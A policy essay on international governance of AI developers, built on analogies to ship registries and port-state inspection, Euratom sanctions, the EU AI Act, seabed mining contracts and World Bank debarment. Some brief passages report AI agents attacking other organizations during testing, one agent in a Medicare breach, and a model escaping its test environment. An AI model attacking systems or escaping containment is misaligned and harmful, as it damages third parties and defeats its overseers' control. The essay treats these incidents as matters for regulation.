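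Big open registries compete on safety records as well as leniency, because charterers, banks and insurers prefer a flag whose ships rarely fail inspections. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, scores flag states on 19 criteria. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reported that the five largest open registries each had at most one potential weakness. The association is not neutral, because shipowners are the registries' customers, but port inspections also suggest that the worst flags are mostly small.

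### The genuine link

Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea seems to rule out flags of convenience by requiring a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but the Convention does not define the link or set a penalty for its absence. A country that suspects poor supervision can report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate.

In 1997 Guinea seized the Saiga, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea later argued that it did not have to recognize that country's claim over the ship because the ship had no genuine link to the country. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999. It held that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states supervise their ships better, not to give other states grounds for challenging a registration.

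A 1986 UN treaty would have required flag states to have some of their nationals among a ship's owners or crew, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect. The countries with the largest open registries had little reason to join, since they would have lost customers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, is now working on guidelines for ship registration, partly to deal with fraud, but they will not be mandatory, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

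An AI treaty that required a "genuine link" between a developer and its home state would probably fail in the same way unless it specified the evidence needed to show that link, such as where the executives work, and let other members act when that evidence was missing.

### Inspection in port

Coastal states eventually found a way to act without the flag state. In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, an American-owned tanker flying the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. France had no control over Liberia's registry, but every country can set conditions for entering its own ports. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), under which they share the work of inspecting foreign ships.

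The system is called port-state control. Inspectors from a country other than the flag state check whether the ship, its equipment and its crew meet international conventions, as the Council of the EU (2024) defined it. The Memorandum itself is a voluntary agreement, but the European Union has since made the inspections compulsory for its members. It works as follows:

1. A shared database gives each ship a risk profile, based on factors such as its age, type, flag, operator and past inspections. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about twice a year and a low-risk one every two or three years.
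2. Inspectors board the ship in port. They start with its certificates and general condition, and look more closely if something seems wrong. High-risk ships get a longer inspection, as do passenger ships, bulk carriers and most tankers over 12 years old.
3. If the faults are dangerous, the inspectors detain the ship until the owner repairs them or agrees to take it to a repair yard.
4. Repeat offenders lose access to all the members' ports. Amended EU rules require this for a ship that has had more than two detentions in 36 months and flies a flag on the low-performance list, according to the European Parliament. A ship can also lose access if it escapes from detention or never arrives at the repair yard.
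5. Every year the Paris MoU publishes a ranking of flags, which feeds back into the risk profiles.

Inspectors checked ships 16,474 times in 2025 and found faults on 9,879 of those occasions, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships 688 times, in 4.18 percent of inspections, up from 4.03 percent in 2024. They also barred ships from the region's ports 19 times, up from 15 the year before.

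Ship safety rules are international, but national officials inspect the ships and can detain them under the port state's own law. Detention hurts the shipowner immediately and the flag state indirectly, when owners move to a flag with a better record.

### The ranking formula

The Paris MoU puts each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list. The upper limit separates grey from black:

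Upper limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, and p is the detention rate that the members will tolerate, set at 7 percent. Setting z at 1.645 makes it unlikely that a flag exceeds the limit through bad luck alone. The 0.5 is a standard correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers.

For a flag with 100 inspections, Np is 7. The square root of 100 × 0.07 × 0.93 is about 2.55, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives 4.20. The upper limit is 7 + 0.5 + 4.20 = 11.70, so the flag goes on the black list if it has 12 or more detentions. The white list uses the same formula with minus signs, which gives 7 − 0.5 − 4.20 = 2.30, so the flag needs two or fewer detentions to qualify.

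The allowance for luck becomes proportionally smaller as the number of inspections grows. Liberia had 6,319 inspections between 2023 and 2025, so its upper limit was 476 detentions, or about 7.5 percent. It had 276 and is on the white list. Cameroon had 138 inspections and a limit of 15 detentions, or about 11 percent. It had 44, nearly three times its limit, and ranked last.

The formula is still in use. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives the same values of p and z, and the current lists are valid until 6 July 2027, according to the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*. A flag can be on the white list with a worse than average record, because 7 percent is well above the average detention rate. Liberia and Panama are both on the white list, though in 2025 inspectors detained 4.7 percent of the Liberian ships they inspected and 5.4 percent of the Panamanian ones, both higher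 than average.

A stricter method will replace the formula in July 2027. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes it for classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships on behalf of flag states, and explains that the method for flags will be consistent with it. A society will rate "high" only if its detention rate is below average, and "low" if the rate is at least twice the average. If flags face the same test, the Marshall Islands (3.2 percent over the past three years) would rate high on current figures, but Liberia (4.4 percent) and Panama (5.9 percent) would drop to medium.

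### Whether inspections make ships safer

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied about 4,000 inspections by Swedish officials between 1996 and 2001 and found that ships had far fewer faults at their next inspection. This is good evidence that owners repair what inspectors find, but fewer recorded faults don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Knapp and Franses (2007) combined inspection records from several regions with casualty records and estimated that inspections somewhat reduce a ship's risk of a very serious accident.

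EU lawmakers have also claimed that ships calling at EU ports became considerably safer over a decade, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)271*. This is weaker evidence, because ships may have become safer for other reasons, and the most dangerous ones may have gone to other ports.

Inspections have also changed how at least one registry behaves. Lloyd's List reported that Panama adopted new age limits after finding that ships older than 15 years accounted for more than 70 percent of its detentions between 2023 and mid-2025. Panama was on the grey list at the time and has since returned to the white list. By June 2025 it had also cancelled 214 registrations under a decree on owners on sanctions lists.

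Owners in the shadow fleet, the tankers, many of them old, that carry oil from sanctioned countries such as Russia and Iran, can avoid this pressure. An owner who loses one flag can look for another or claim a registration that does not exist. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reported that false flags are still spreading. The Paris MoU warned that some substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, so inspectors never board them.

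The ranking also misses these ships. Gabon's registry attracted many shadow tankers in 2023 and 2024, but Paris MoU inspectors inspected only two Gabonese ships in 2025 and detained neither. That was too few inspections for Gabon to appear on any of the three lists.

On 25 December 2024, a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, and Finnish authorities suspected that the Eagle S, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, had cut it with its anchor. They ordered the ship into Finnish waters, where inspectors found 32 faults and detained it. Without that order, it would have sailed on to Egypt without a Finnish inspection. In October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the criminal case against three of the ship's officers because it found that Finland had no jurisdiction over the incident.

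### What could serve as a port for AI

A ship has to enter a port to unload its cargo, but a developer can serve Australian customers from a data center in Virginia. Other people can also copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run them somewhere else. Still, most developers need customers, computers and chips, and governments could set conditions on access to all three.

Market entry is the closest counterpart to a port. The EU's AI Act already covers developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. Italy's data protection authority did something like detaining a ship in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 the authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek, and its app disappeared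 from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published its model's weights, so Italians could still download the model or use a copy hosted by another company.

A regulator can detain a ship in port, but blocking one copy of a model does not stop the others from running. Safety checks on an open-weight model therefore have to happen before its release. Licensing training runs, as Trager and colleagues propose, suits this problem better than checking models at the point of sale.

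Checks at market entry also miss models that a company uses only internally. In that respect, the OpenAI agent in the Medicare breach was like a tanker passing the coast without calling at a port. Australia could respond by making the sale of any OpenAI product conditional on how the company tests all its models, including unreleased ones. That would work only if OpenAI valued the Australian market enough to comply. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Australia is a much smaller market.

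Cloud providers could perform a similar check by refusing to rent large amounts of computing power to unlicensed developers. This would affect both training and popular services, since serving millions of users takes many chips. But Trager and colleagues pointed out that using a finished model takes relatively little computing power, so a small group with a copied model might not need a large cloud provider. Google could also avoid the check because it has its own data centers.

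Controlling the supply of AI chips is more like regulating shipyards than inspecting ships in port, because production is concentrated in both industries. Yards in China, South Korea and Japan built about 91 percent of the gross tonnage completed in 2025, according to UNCTAD, and only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips. A ship can sail for 25 years, whereas a frontier developer needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. Trade limits on uncertified states would therefore put pressure on developers more often than shipyard rules do on shipowners, but would do little about existing models.

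All of these checks depend on many countries taking part. A tanker that European ports turn away can sell its oil elsewhere, and a developer that loses its European customers may keep its American ones. Governments can also misuse the checks. In January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court cancelled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two ports at the Panama Canal. China soon detained many more Panama-flagged ships, and owners left Panama's registry in record numbers, The Maritime Executive reported. A government could use AI safety checks in the same way, to punish another country over an unrelated dispute. An international agency could make this harder by setting common standards and requiring governments to publish their reasons for excluding a model.

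The agency could not copy the ranking formula unchanged. If a country had three frontier developers and inspectors visited each one ten times, N would be 30 and the upper limit 4.9, so the country could have four serious failures and stay off the black list. That may be acceptable for faulty fire doors, but one serious failure at a frontier developer could be a disaster. With so few developers, the agency would do better to judge each one individually.

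### What would make it costly for a developer to move

There is no clear public case of a frontier developer moving to another country to escape safety rules. The closest example may be Manus, a company founded in China that builds AI agents. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, apparently to deal more easily with American investors and suppliers. When Meta agreed to buy the company, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal, so the move had not freed Manus from Chinese oversight.

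Changing a ship's flag is mostly paperwork. A frontier developer can form a company in another country almost as easily, but moving its business there is much harder. Its researchers may refuse to go, and few countries could quickly supply the enormous amount of electricity its data centers need. An American developer would still depend on American chips, and it might lose government contracts. These obstacles would probably deter most developers from moving their whole business, at least while complying with the rules is less of a burden than moving.

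A developer is more likely to move part of its business than all of it. It could keep its headquarters in California and carry out its riskiest training runs in a country with weaker rules. It could also bluff about leaving. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. He withdrew the threat within days, but other governments might give in to a similar threat.

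An AI treaty could discourage both kinds of move. US tax law generally treats a company that reincorporates abroad as American if its former shareholders still own at least 80 percent of it. The treaty could similarly keep a developer under its old home state's supervision until another member formally accepted responsibility for it. For a partial move, the treaty could require the home state to apply its safety rules to the developer's training runs abroad.

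The treaty could also give each developer and each large model a permanent number, like the IMO number a ship keeps when its owner changes its name or flag. Inspectors can use the IMO number to find a ship's inspection history, and a new regulator could likewise look up earlier test results and incidents for a developer or model. Developers and data centers would have to report under these numbers, because a renamed model, unlike a renamed ship, can enter a jurisdiction without anyone seeing it arrive.

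## International bodies with legal power over companies

States have given a few international bodies the power to give orders directly to companies, and sometimes to punish them, whereas port inspectors act under national law. Such bodies exist for nuclear fuel, AI models and mining on the ocean floor.

### Euratom and the plant at Lingen

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, dates from 1957. It is legally separate from the European Union but shares its members and institutions, including the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Under the Euratom Treaty, a company that runs a nuclear plant owes duties directly to the Commission. It has to describe the plant, keep accounts of its nuclear material and give notice of certain exports. The Commission's inspectors can enter any place, see any data and question anyone who works with the material. If a company turns them away,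 the Commission can get an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, and national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

In May 1990 Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), an American-owned company, lost track of some enriched uranium at its plant in Lingen, Germany. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990 relating to a procedure* (1990), workers left a pallet of containers holding about 147 kilograms of uranium material beside the storage area for empty containers. Three days later another employee assumed the containers were empty, replaced their radioactivity labels and loaded them onto an ordinary lorry. The containers travelled by air from Luxembourg to Seattle and then went on to the parent company's plant in Richland, Washington, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium on 15 May. The Lingen plant, which had not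 noticed the loss, informed the Commission the next day.

The Commission held a hearing in July and found that ANF had broken its duties on record-keeping and export notices. Article 83 of the Treaty offered four sanctions, in order of severity:

1. A warning.
2. The loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance.
3. Up to four months under outside administrators.
4. The loss of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

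The Commission accepted that nobody had acted deliberately, but it considered a warning too weak and chose the third sanction. For four months, administrators could enter every office, read every document and give any instruction to managers or staff, though only on matters connected with nuclear safeguards. The Commission addressed its decision to the company and sent Germany a copy, but the Treaty required Germany to agree on who the administrators would be. The German government consented by letter before the Commission appointed them (European Commission, 1990).

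ANF challenged the sanction in October. According to the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990), the company argued that inspections would have been enough, because the state of Lower Saxony had already ordered tighter security and ANF had added its own measures. An appeal under Article 83 suspends the sanction unless the Court decides otherwise. The Court ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ended, and by then ANF no longer objected to the administrators staying. The judgment on the challenge itself, the Court of Justice's *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), came more than two years after the administrators had left.

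The fourth sanction is a serious threat because a fuel plant cannot work without uranium. In 1990 the Euratom Supply Agency wrote to the US government to certify that ANF's Lingen plant had Euratom's permission to receive American uranium. The letter supported an application to export 62,000 kilograms.

Euratom's powers also cover public bodies. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992 relating to a procedure* (1992) applied the same article to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's site at Dounreay in Scotland.

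### The European Commission and AI developers

The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers over their developers:

- **Information (Article 91).** It can ask a developer for documents showing that it complies with Article 53, which covers general-purpose models, and Article 55, which adds duties for models that pose systemic risks.
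- **Evaluation (Article 92).** It can test a model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the source code.
- **Restriction (Article 93).** It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Fines (Article 101).** It can fine a developer up to the Act's ceiling, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. The limit of 3 percent of worldwide turnover exceeds the alternative of €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion could owe €600 million.

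The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", which sounds more optional. The title probably makes little difference, because Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

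In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their agents attacked other organizations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market, and these agents were being tested when they attacked. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. If the courts accept this interpretation, the Commission could act on some incidents that a check at market entry would miss, but only after the model had escaped.

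The Act's newest rule took effect on 2 December. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office both enforce the ban. The Commission does not yet appear to have fined a developer under the Act, and it may be short of staff. Its model-evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

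### Mining contracts and The Metals Company

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A private company needs both a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority. The contract gives the company the exclusive right to explore an area. The sponsoring state must exercise the due diligence described in the 2011 advisory opinion, but the company also owes duties directly to the Authority. The Authority can suspend or terminate the contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, and can fine the company for lesser ones.

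The Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds two of them through subsidiaries. Nauru, now officially Naoero, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Limited. But the Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining, and in March 2025 The Metals Company announced that a new American subsidiary would apply to the US government instead.

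The United States has not joined the Convention. A 1980 statute lets its ocean agency, NOAA, license American companies to mine the international seabed, and the US government regards such mining as a freedom of the high seas. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) recalls that the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that unilateral action would violate international law. President Trump nevertheless ordered US agencies to speed up permits in April 2025. Since then:

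- **July 2025.** The Authority's Council, which has 36 member states, asked for information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. The Metals Company planned to keep its contracts while applying through the United States, and a spokesperson said that its subsidiaries complied fully with them, according to RNZ (2025).
- **January 2026.** NOAA let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, and the American subsidiary did so the next day. It asked to mine 65,000 square kilometers, up from 25,000, and part of the area overlaps with its sister companies' contracts, as Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explained.
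- **March 2026.** The Authority told NORI and TOML that they needed "specific attention" for possible non-compliance. It asked whether they had helped anyone obtain seabed minerals outside the Convention or had shared contract data.
- **June 2026.** Both companies sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, complaining that it had not told them the basis for its suspicions. Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, notes that these were the first contentious cases the Chamber had ever received.
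- **18 July 2026.** The Chamber let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions.
- **20 July 2026.** The International Seabed Authority (2026) extended NORI's contract by five years. Several Council members stressed that this did not settle the inquiry.
- **September 2026.** Conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application without releasing the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).
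- **November 2026.** The Metals Company expected NOAA to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application. Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* made clear that this is a step before the permit itself. The company's shares still rose 13 percent that morning, as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported.

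Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría found that at least seven had filed about a dozen applications with NOAA since April 2025. In the Pacific region that has drawn most of the interest, companies have sought or obtained areas from the United States that total about half of what the Authority has under contract.

The Authority could terminate NORI's contract if it proves a serious breach. The Metals Company evidently values the contract, since it applied to extend it and went to court partly to protect the extension. But termination would also end much of the Authority's power over the group, because the group's applicant in the United States is a legally separate company that has no contract with the Authority. According to Antsygina, one judge suggested that the Chamber could later decide whether the group had misused this separation to evade the treaty. An AI agency would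 face the same problem if its rules bound only the subsidiary that signed up, so the rules would need to cover a developer's parent and sister companies too.

### When direct powers work

These cases suggest four conditions for direct regulation:

| Condition | Euratom | EU AI Act | Seabed Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| States have transferred the power | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the United States |
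| A court reviews decisions | Court of Justice | Court of Justice | Seabed Disputes Chamber, within limits |
| The regulator controls something companies need | Nuclear material | Access to the European market | Rights to seabed minerals that its members recognize |
| Companies cannot easily leave | A plant cannot move | Leaving means losing European customers | A company can apply to the United States |

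A worldwide AI agency would have legal power over companies only if the developers' home states agreed. Some constitutions make this easier than others. Germany's expressly lets the federal parliament transfer sovereign powers to international organizations, while the US Constitution has no such clause. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, were not law that American courts could enforce. It thought treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions. Congress might get around this by passing each of the agency's rules as a statute, but the agency would then be regulating companies largely through the US government.

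A court would be easier to create. States could set up a new tribunal or give the job to an existing one, as they did with the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

The agency would control nothing that developers need unless its member states gave it that control, for example by letting it decide which developers may buy advanced chips, rent large data centers or sell in their markets. The agency could then use contracts, as the Seabed Authority does, to grant access to developers that accept its inspections and penalties. Barring companies from contracts, as the World Bank does with corrupt suppliers, would also work only if the agency had something to offer them.

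The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The Metals Company had to create a subsidiary to come under American law, but OpenAI and Anthropic are already American. If the United States stayed out, these developers could refuse the agency's contract and keep their home market and their chips. They would lose foreign customers only if other governments were willing to give up American models. If the United States and China joined, companies would lose the most obvious ways to avoid the agency, though either country could later leave, as Britain left Euratom in 2020 when it left the European Union.

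### The case for direct regulation

The argument for giving an agency power over developers goes roughly like this:

1. A few companies have the most advanced AI, so one agency could supervise all of them.
2. Their home states have economic and military reasons to protect them from strict supervision.
3. If the agency has to go through governments, it loses time and information.
4. An agency with no company of its own to favor could treat all developers alike.
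5. States should therefore let the agency bind and penalize developers itself.

The first premise is true for now, but having few companies to supervise does not guarantee quick supervision. The Seabed Authority has only about 30 contracts. It began asking about possible breaches in July 2025, and its legal and technical commission has yet to explain its questions to the contractors. The Council has given the commission until the end of a session that will probably fall in July 2027 to do so. AI capability may also spread to more companies, and supervising them would require more inspectors.

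The seabed dispute provides some evidence for the second premise. Naoero insisted on taking part in the case over NORI, and its vice-president spoke at the hearing. The Authority tried to have Naoero's invitation withdrawn, but the Chamber held that a sponsoring state has a right to participate (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority*, 2026). However, a home state does not always resist, since Germany helped choose the administrators for the Lingen plant.

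The second premise is also a problem for the conclusion, because a government that wants to protect its developers has the same reason to refuse the agency power over them. Supporters can answer that a government might accept a general rule before it has a particular company to rescue, because the rule would also restrain foreign rivals. That is plausible, but it requires the government to trust the agency to enforce the rule against those rivals.

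The Lingen case partly contradicts the third premise, about time. ANF told the Commission about the lost uranium within a day of learning of it, without going through a government. But officials from Lower Saxony visited the plant on 29 May and then ordered tighter security, while the Commission did not impose its sanction until 1 August. A national regulator can be quicker because it is nearby and already has the legal powers. Direct regulation saves time mainly when the national regulator is unwilling to act or does not exist.

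The premise is stronger for gathering information. The European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic without waiting for an American regulator to ask them and forward the replies. But an agency can receive reports directly from developers without having the power to fine them. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). National law could impose both the standards and the duty to report. A few days before the scientists' call, Virkkunen had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with AI systems that get out of control.

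Direct regulation lets an agency treat companies evenly, but only where it has authority. Euratom used the same treaty article against a private German plant and a British public body. The Seabed Authority can hold all its contractors to the same rules, but not a company that mines under an American permit. An international AI agency that covered American developers but not Chinese ones, or the reverse, would give the uncovered companies an advantage. The agency could also favor the states that pay most of its budget.

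The premises therefore support direct reporting and inspection better than direct penalties. An agency could learn much of what it needs without punishing anyone, as long as home states made developers cooperate. Direct penalties would be most useful where a home state refused to act, but the agency could impose them only if that state had already given it the power.

The case for an international body does not depend on giving it powers over companies. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argued that national rules conflict when AI affects several countries, and that national policymakers have limited ability and willingness to control their decisions' effects abroad. But the body they proposed was a forum where governments, industry and academics would discuss policy and set standards.

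### Legitimacy and the right to a court

Direct regulation also raises the question of why a company should have to obey foreign officials. EU voters elect the parliament that helped pass the AI Act. A worldwide agency would probably have no elected parliament, and Americans could not vote its leaders out if they disliked its rules for American developers. Erdélyi and Goldsmith pointed out that people are more likely to accept international rules that fit their moral values, which differ between cultures. A narrow mandate would help, because governments with very different views on free speech might still agree that an AI agent should not hack into hospitals' computers.

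National control has a similar weakness, as Dutch users found when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models. An agency in which both countries voted would at least give the Netherlands some influence, though the United States would have less control than it has now.

A company that faces penalties also needs a court where it can challenge them. National courts often cannot hear the challenge, because international organizations usually have immunity there. If the agency had no tribunal of its own, national judges might refuse to enforce its decisions. In a similar case, the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as the UN Security Council required after putting him on a terrorism list. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had been given no proper chance to answer the evidence or obtain judicial review.

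In the seabed case, the Authority argued that Article 189 of the Convention denied the Chamber jurisdiction, because the judges may not rule on how the Authority uses its discretion. The Chamber provisionally answered that it would not second-guess the Authority's judgment but could check whether the Authority had followed due process, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). A similar division would suit AI, since judges can tell more easily whether a developer had a chance to respond than whether its model is dangerous. But the developer would have little protection if the agency judged a safe model to be dangerous. The EU's judges have wider powers, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act.

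The agency's founders would also have to decide whether an appeal suspends its decisions. Under Euratom's rule, ANF's appeal suspended the sanction for two months, which did little harm because the company cooperated. If an AI developer could suspend an order to stop a training run by appealing, it might finish the run before the court ruled. If appeals never suspended orders, a developer could lose months of work to a mistaken one. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, the Seabed Authority generally has to let a contractor go to court before it carries out a penalty or terminates a contract, but its emergency orders take effect at once. An AI agency could likewise stop a dangerous run immediately, subject to a court hearing within days, and wait for the final judgment before collecting a fine.

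## Penalizing companies by excluding them: World Bank debarment

Euratom, the European Commission and the Seabed Authority can penalize companies because states gave them that power by treaty or legislation. The World Bank has penalized companies since 1999, although no treaty binds those companies. It lends governments money for roads, clinics and power lines, and the governments hire contractors to do the work. If the Bank finds that a contractor cheated, it can debar the company, excluding it from contracts the Bank finances.

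A company agrees to the possibility of debarment when it bids for Bank-financed work. Miller (2025) explained in *World Bank Group Integrity Compliance Office* that borrowing governments must apply the Bank's anti-corruption guidelines, which set out the Bank's rights to inspect, audit and sanction. The guidelines cover fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion and obstruction. No parliament has to pass an implementing law, and the company's home state does not have to approve the penalty. But only companies that seek Bank-financed work agree to these rules.

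### From complaint to release

A contested case goes through four stages:

1. **Investigation.** The Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency looks into complaints. In the year to June 2025 it received 4,268 and opened 65 investigations of outside parties, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026).
2. **First decision.** The Suspension and Debarment Officer reviews the evidence. If it is sufficient, the officer sends the company a notice with a recommended sanction, and usually suspends it from new contracts at once. The company can reply with an explanation. If it does not appeal, the sanction takes effect.
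3. **Appeal.** The Sanctions Board, whose members come from outside the Bank, considers the case afresh. Appeals have taken about ten months on average over the past decade.
4. **Release.** The Integrity Compliance Office checks whether the company has met the conditions for becoming eligible again.

The investigators have to show that misconduct more likely than not occurred, a much lower standard than a criminal court applies. The company can negotiate a settlement at any stage.

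The World Bank's *WBG Sanctioning Guidelines* (2024) start from a three-year debarment with conditional release, which excludes a company for at least three years and until it meets certain conditions, often including a program to prevent further misconduct. The guidelines suggest adding one to five years for severe misconduct and another one to five for harm, such as danger to public safety, then deducting up to half for cooperation. For example, adding two years for senior managers' involvement and two for danger to the public, then deducting 40 percent for cooperation, would give a minimum of 4.2 years. The guidelines leave the final choice to the decision-maker, who can also impose conditional non-debarment, which lets a company stay eligible as long as it meets certain conditions.

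The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion Fiscal Year 2025* lists 23 companies and five individuals that the Bank debarred in the year to June 2025, for minimum periods ranging from 15 months to almost five and a half years. Sixteen of the 28 had settled and the other 12 had not appealed. The Sanctions Board debarred nobody that year and cleared two companies and one individual.

### The 2010 cross-debarment agreement

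A company debarred by the World Bank could look for work financed by another development bank. To prevent this, the World Bank and the African, Asian, European and Inter-American development banks agreed in April 2010 to enforce each other's debarments. The agreement covers public debarments of more than a year, and a bank can opt out of enforcing one for legal or institutional reasons.

In the year to June 2025, the World Bank enforced 20 debarments imposed by the other banks, 16 of them by the Inter-American Development Bank. They included an 11-year debarment of Telconet, an Ecuadorian telecommunications company, for corruption. Mayer Brown reported that the World Bank also notified the other banks of 26 of its own debarments that year.

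Debarment can have consequences beyond the five banks. The World Bank makes all its sanctions public, and Mayer Brown explained that lenders, business partners and possible buyers of a company often treat debarment as a warning about its integrity. Debarment can also affect how the US government assesses a contractor. None of these parties has promised to exclude a debarred company, so the effect depends on how much the debarment worries them.

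### SNC-Lavalin and the Padma Bridge

The World Bank had agreed to help finance the Padma Bridge in Bangladesh, a $2.9 billion project. A subsidiary of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering group, bid to supervise the construction for the government. The Bank's investigators came to suspect that the company was planning to bribe Bangladeshi officials to win the contract.

The World Bank (2012) says it gave its evidence to the Bangladeshi authorities in September 2011 and April 2012 and urged them to investigate. By the beginning of April 2012 it had also suspended the subsidiary from bidding on new projects, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *World Bank temporarily suspends SNC-Lavalin subsidiary's bidding rights* (2012). This was a year before the final sanction. The Bank later withdrew its credit of about $1.2 billion, and Bangladesh built the bridge with its own money.

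On 17 April 2013 the World Bank (2013) announced a settlement that debarred SNC-Lavalin Inc. and more than 100 affiliates for ten years, the longest debarment a company had ever accepted in a settlement with the Bank. The settlement also covered misconduct in a Cambodian electricity project. SNC-Lavalin Inc. represented more than 60 percent of the group's business. The rest of the group received a conditional non-debarment, which let it keep bidding as long as it complied with the agreement. According to SNC-Lavalin (2013), the settlement included no financial penalty and its specific terms were confidential.

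The agreement allowed release after eight years for good behavior, and the Bank lifted the debarment in April 2021. An independent monitor had confirmed that the company met its conditions, according to Willkie's *SNC-Lavalin announces end of World Bank debarment* (2021). By then the company had appointed a chief integrity officer, set up a whistleblower hotline and begun vetting everyone it did business with. But Canadian prosecutors had also pursued it over payments in Libya, so pressure from the Bank was not the company's only reason to reform.

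### The Bank's files in a Canadian court

The Bank had shared some of its findings with the Canadian police, who used them to obtain wiretaps. Prosecutors then charged three former SNC-Lavalin employees and a businessman with bribing foreign officials. To challenge the wiretaps, the accused wanted two of the Bank's investigators to testify and hand over documents. An Ontario court ordered this in 2014, but the Supreme Court of Canada set the order aside in April 2016.

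In *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016), the Supreme Court of Canada relied on a Canadian statute that gives effect to the Bank's founding agreements. The statute makes the Bank's archives inviolable, and the judges took this to mean that nobody can search them or compel the Bank to produce them. If the Bank shares a document, only the copy it hands over loses this protection. The Bank's staff are also immune from legal process for their official acts unless the Bank expressly waives that immunity. The judges added that, even without immunity, the documents were not relevant enough to justify ordering the Bank to produce them.

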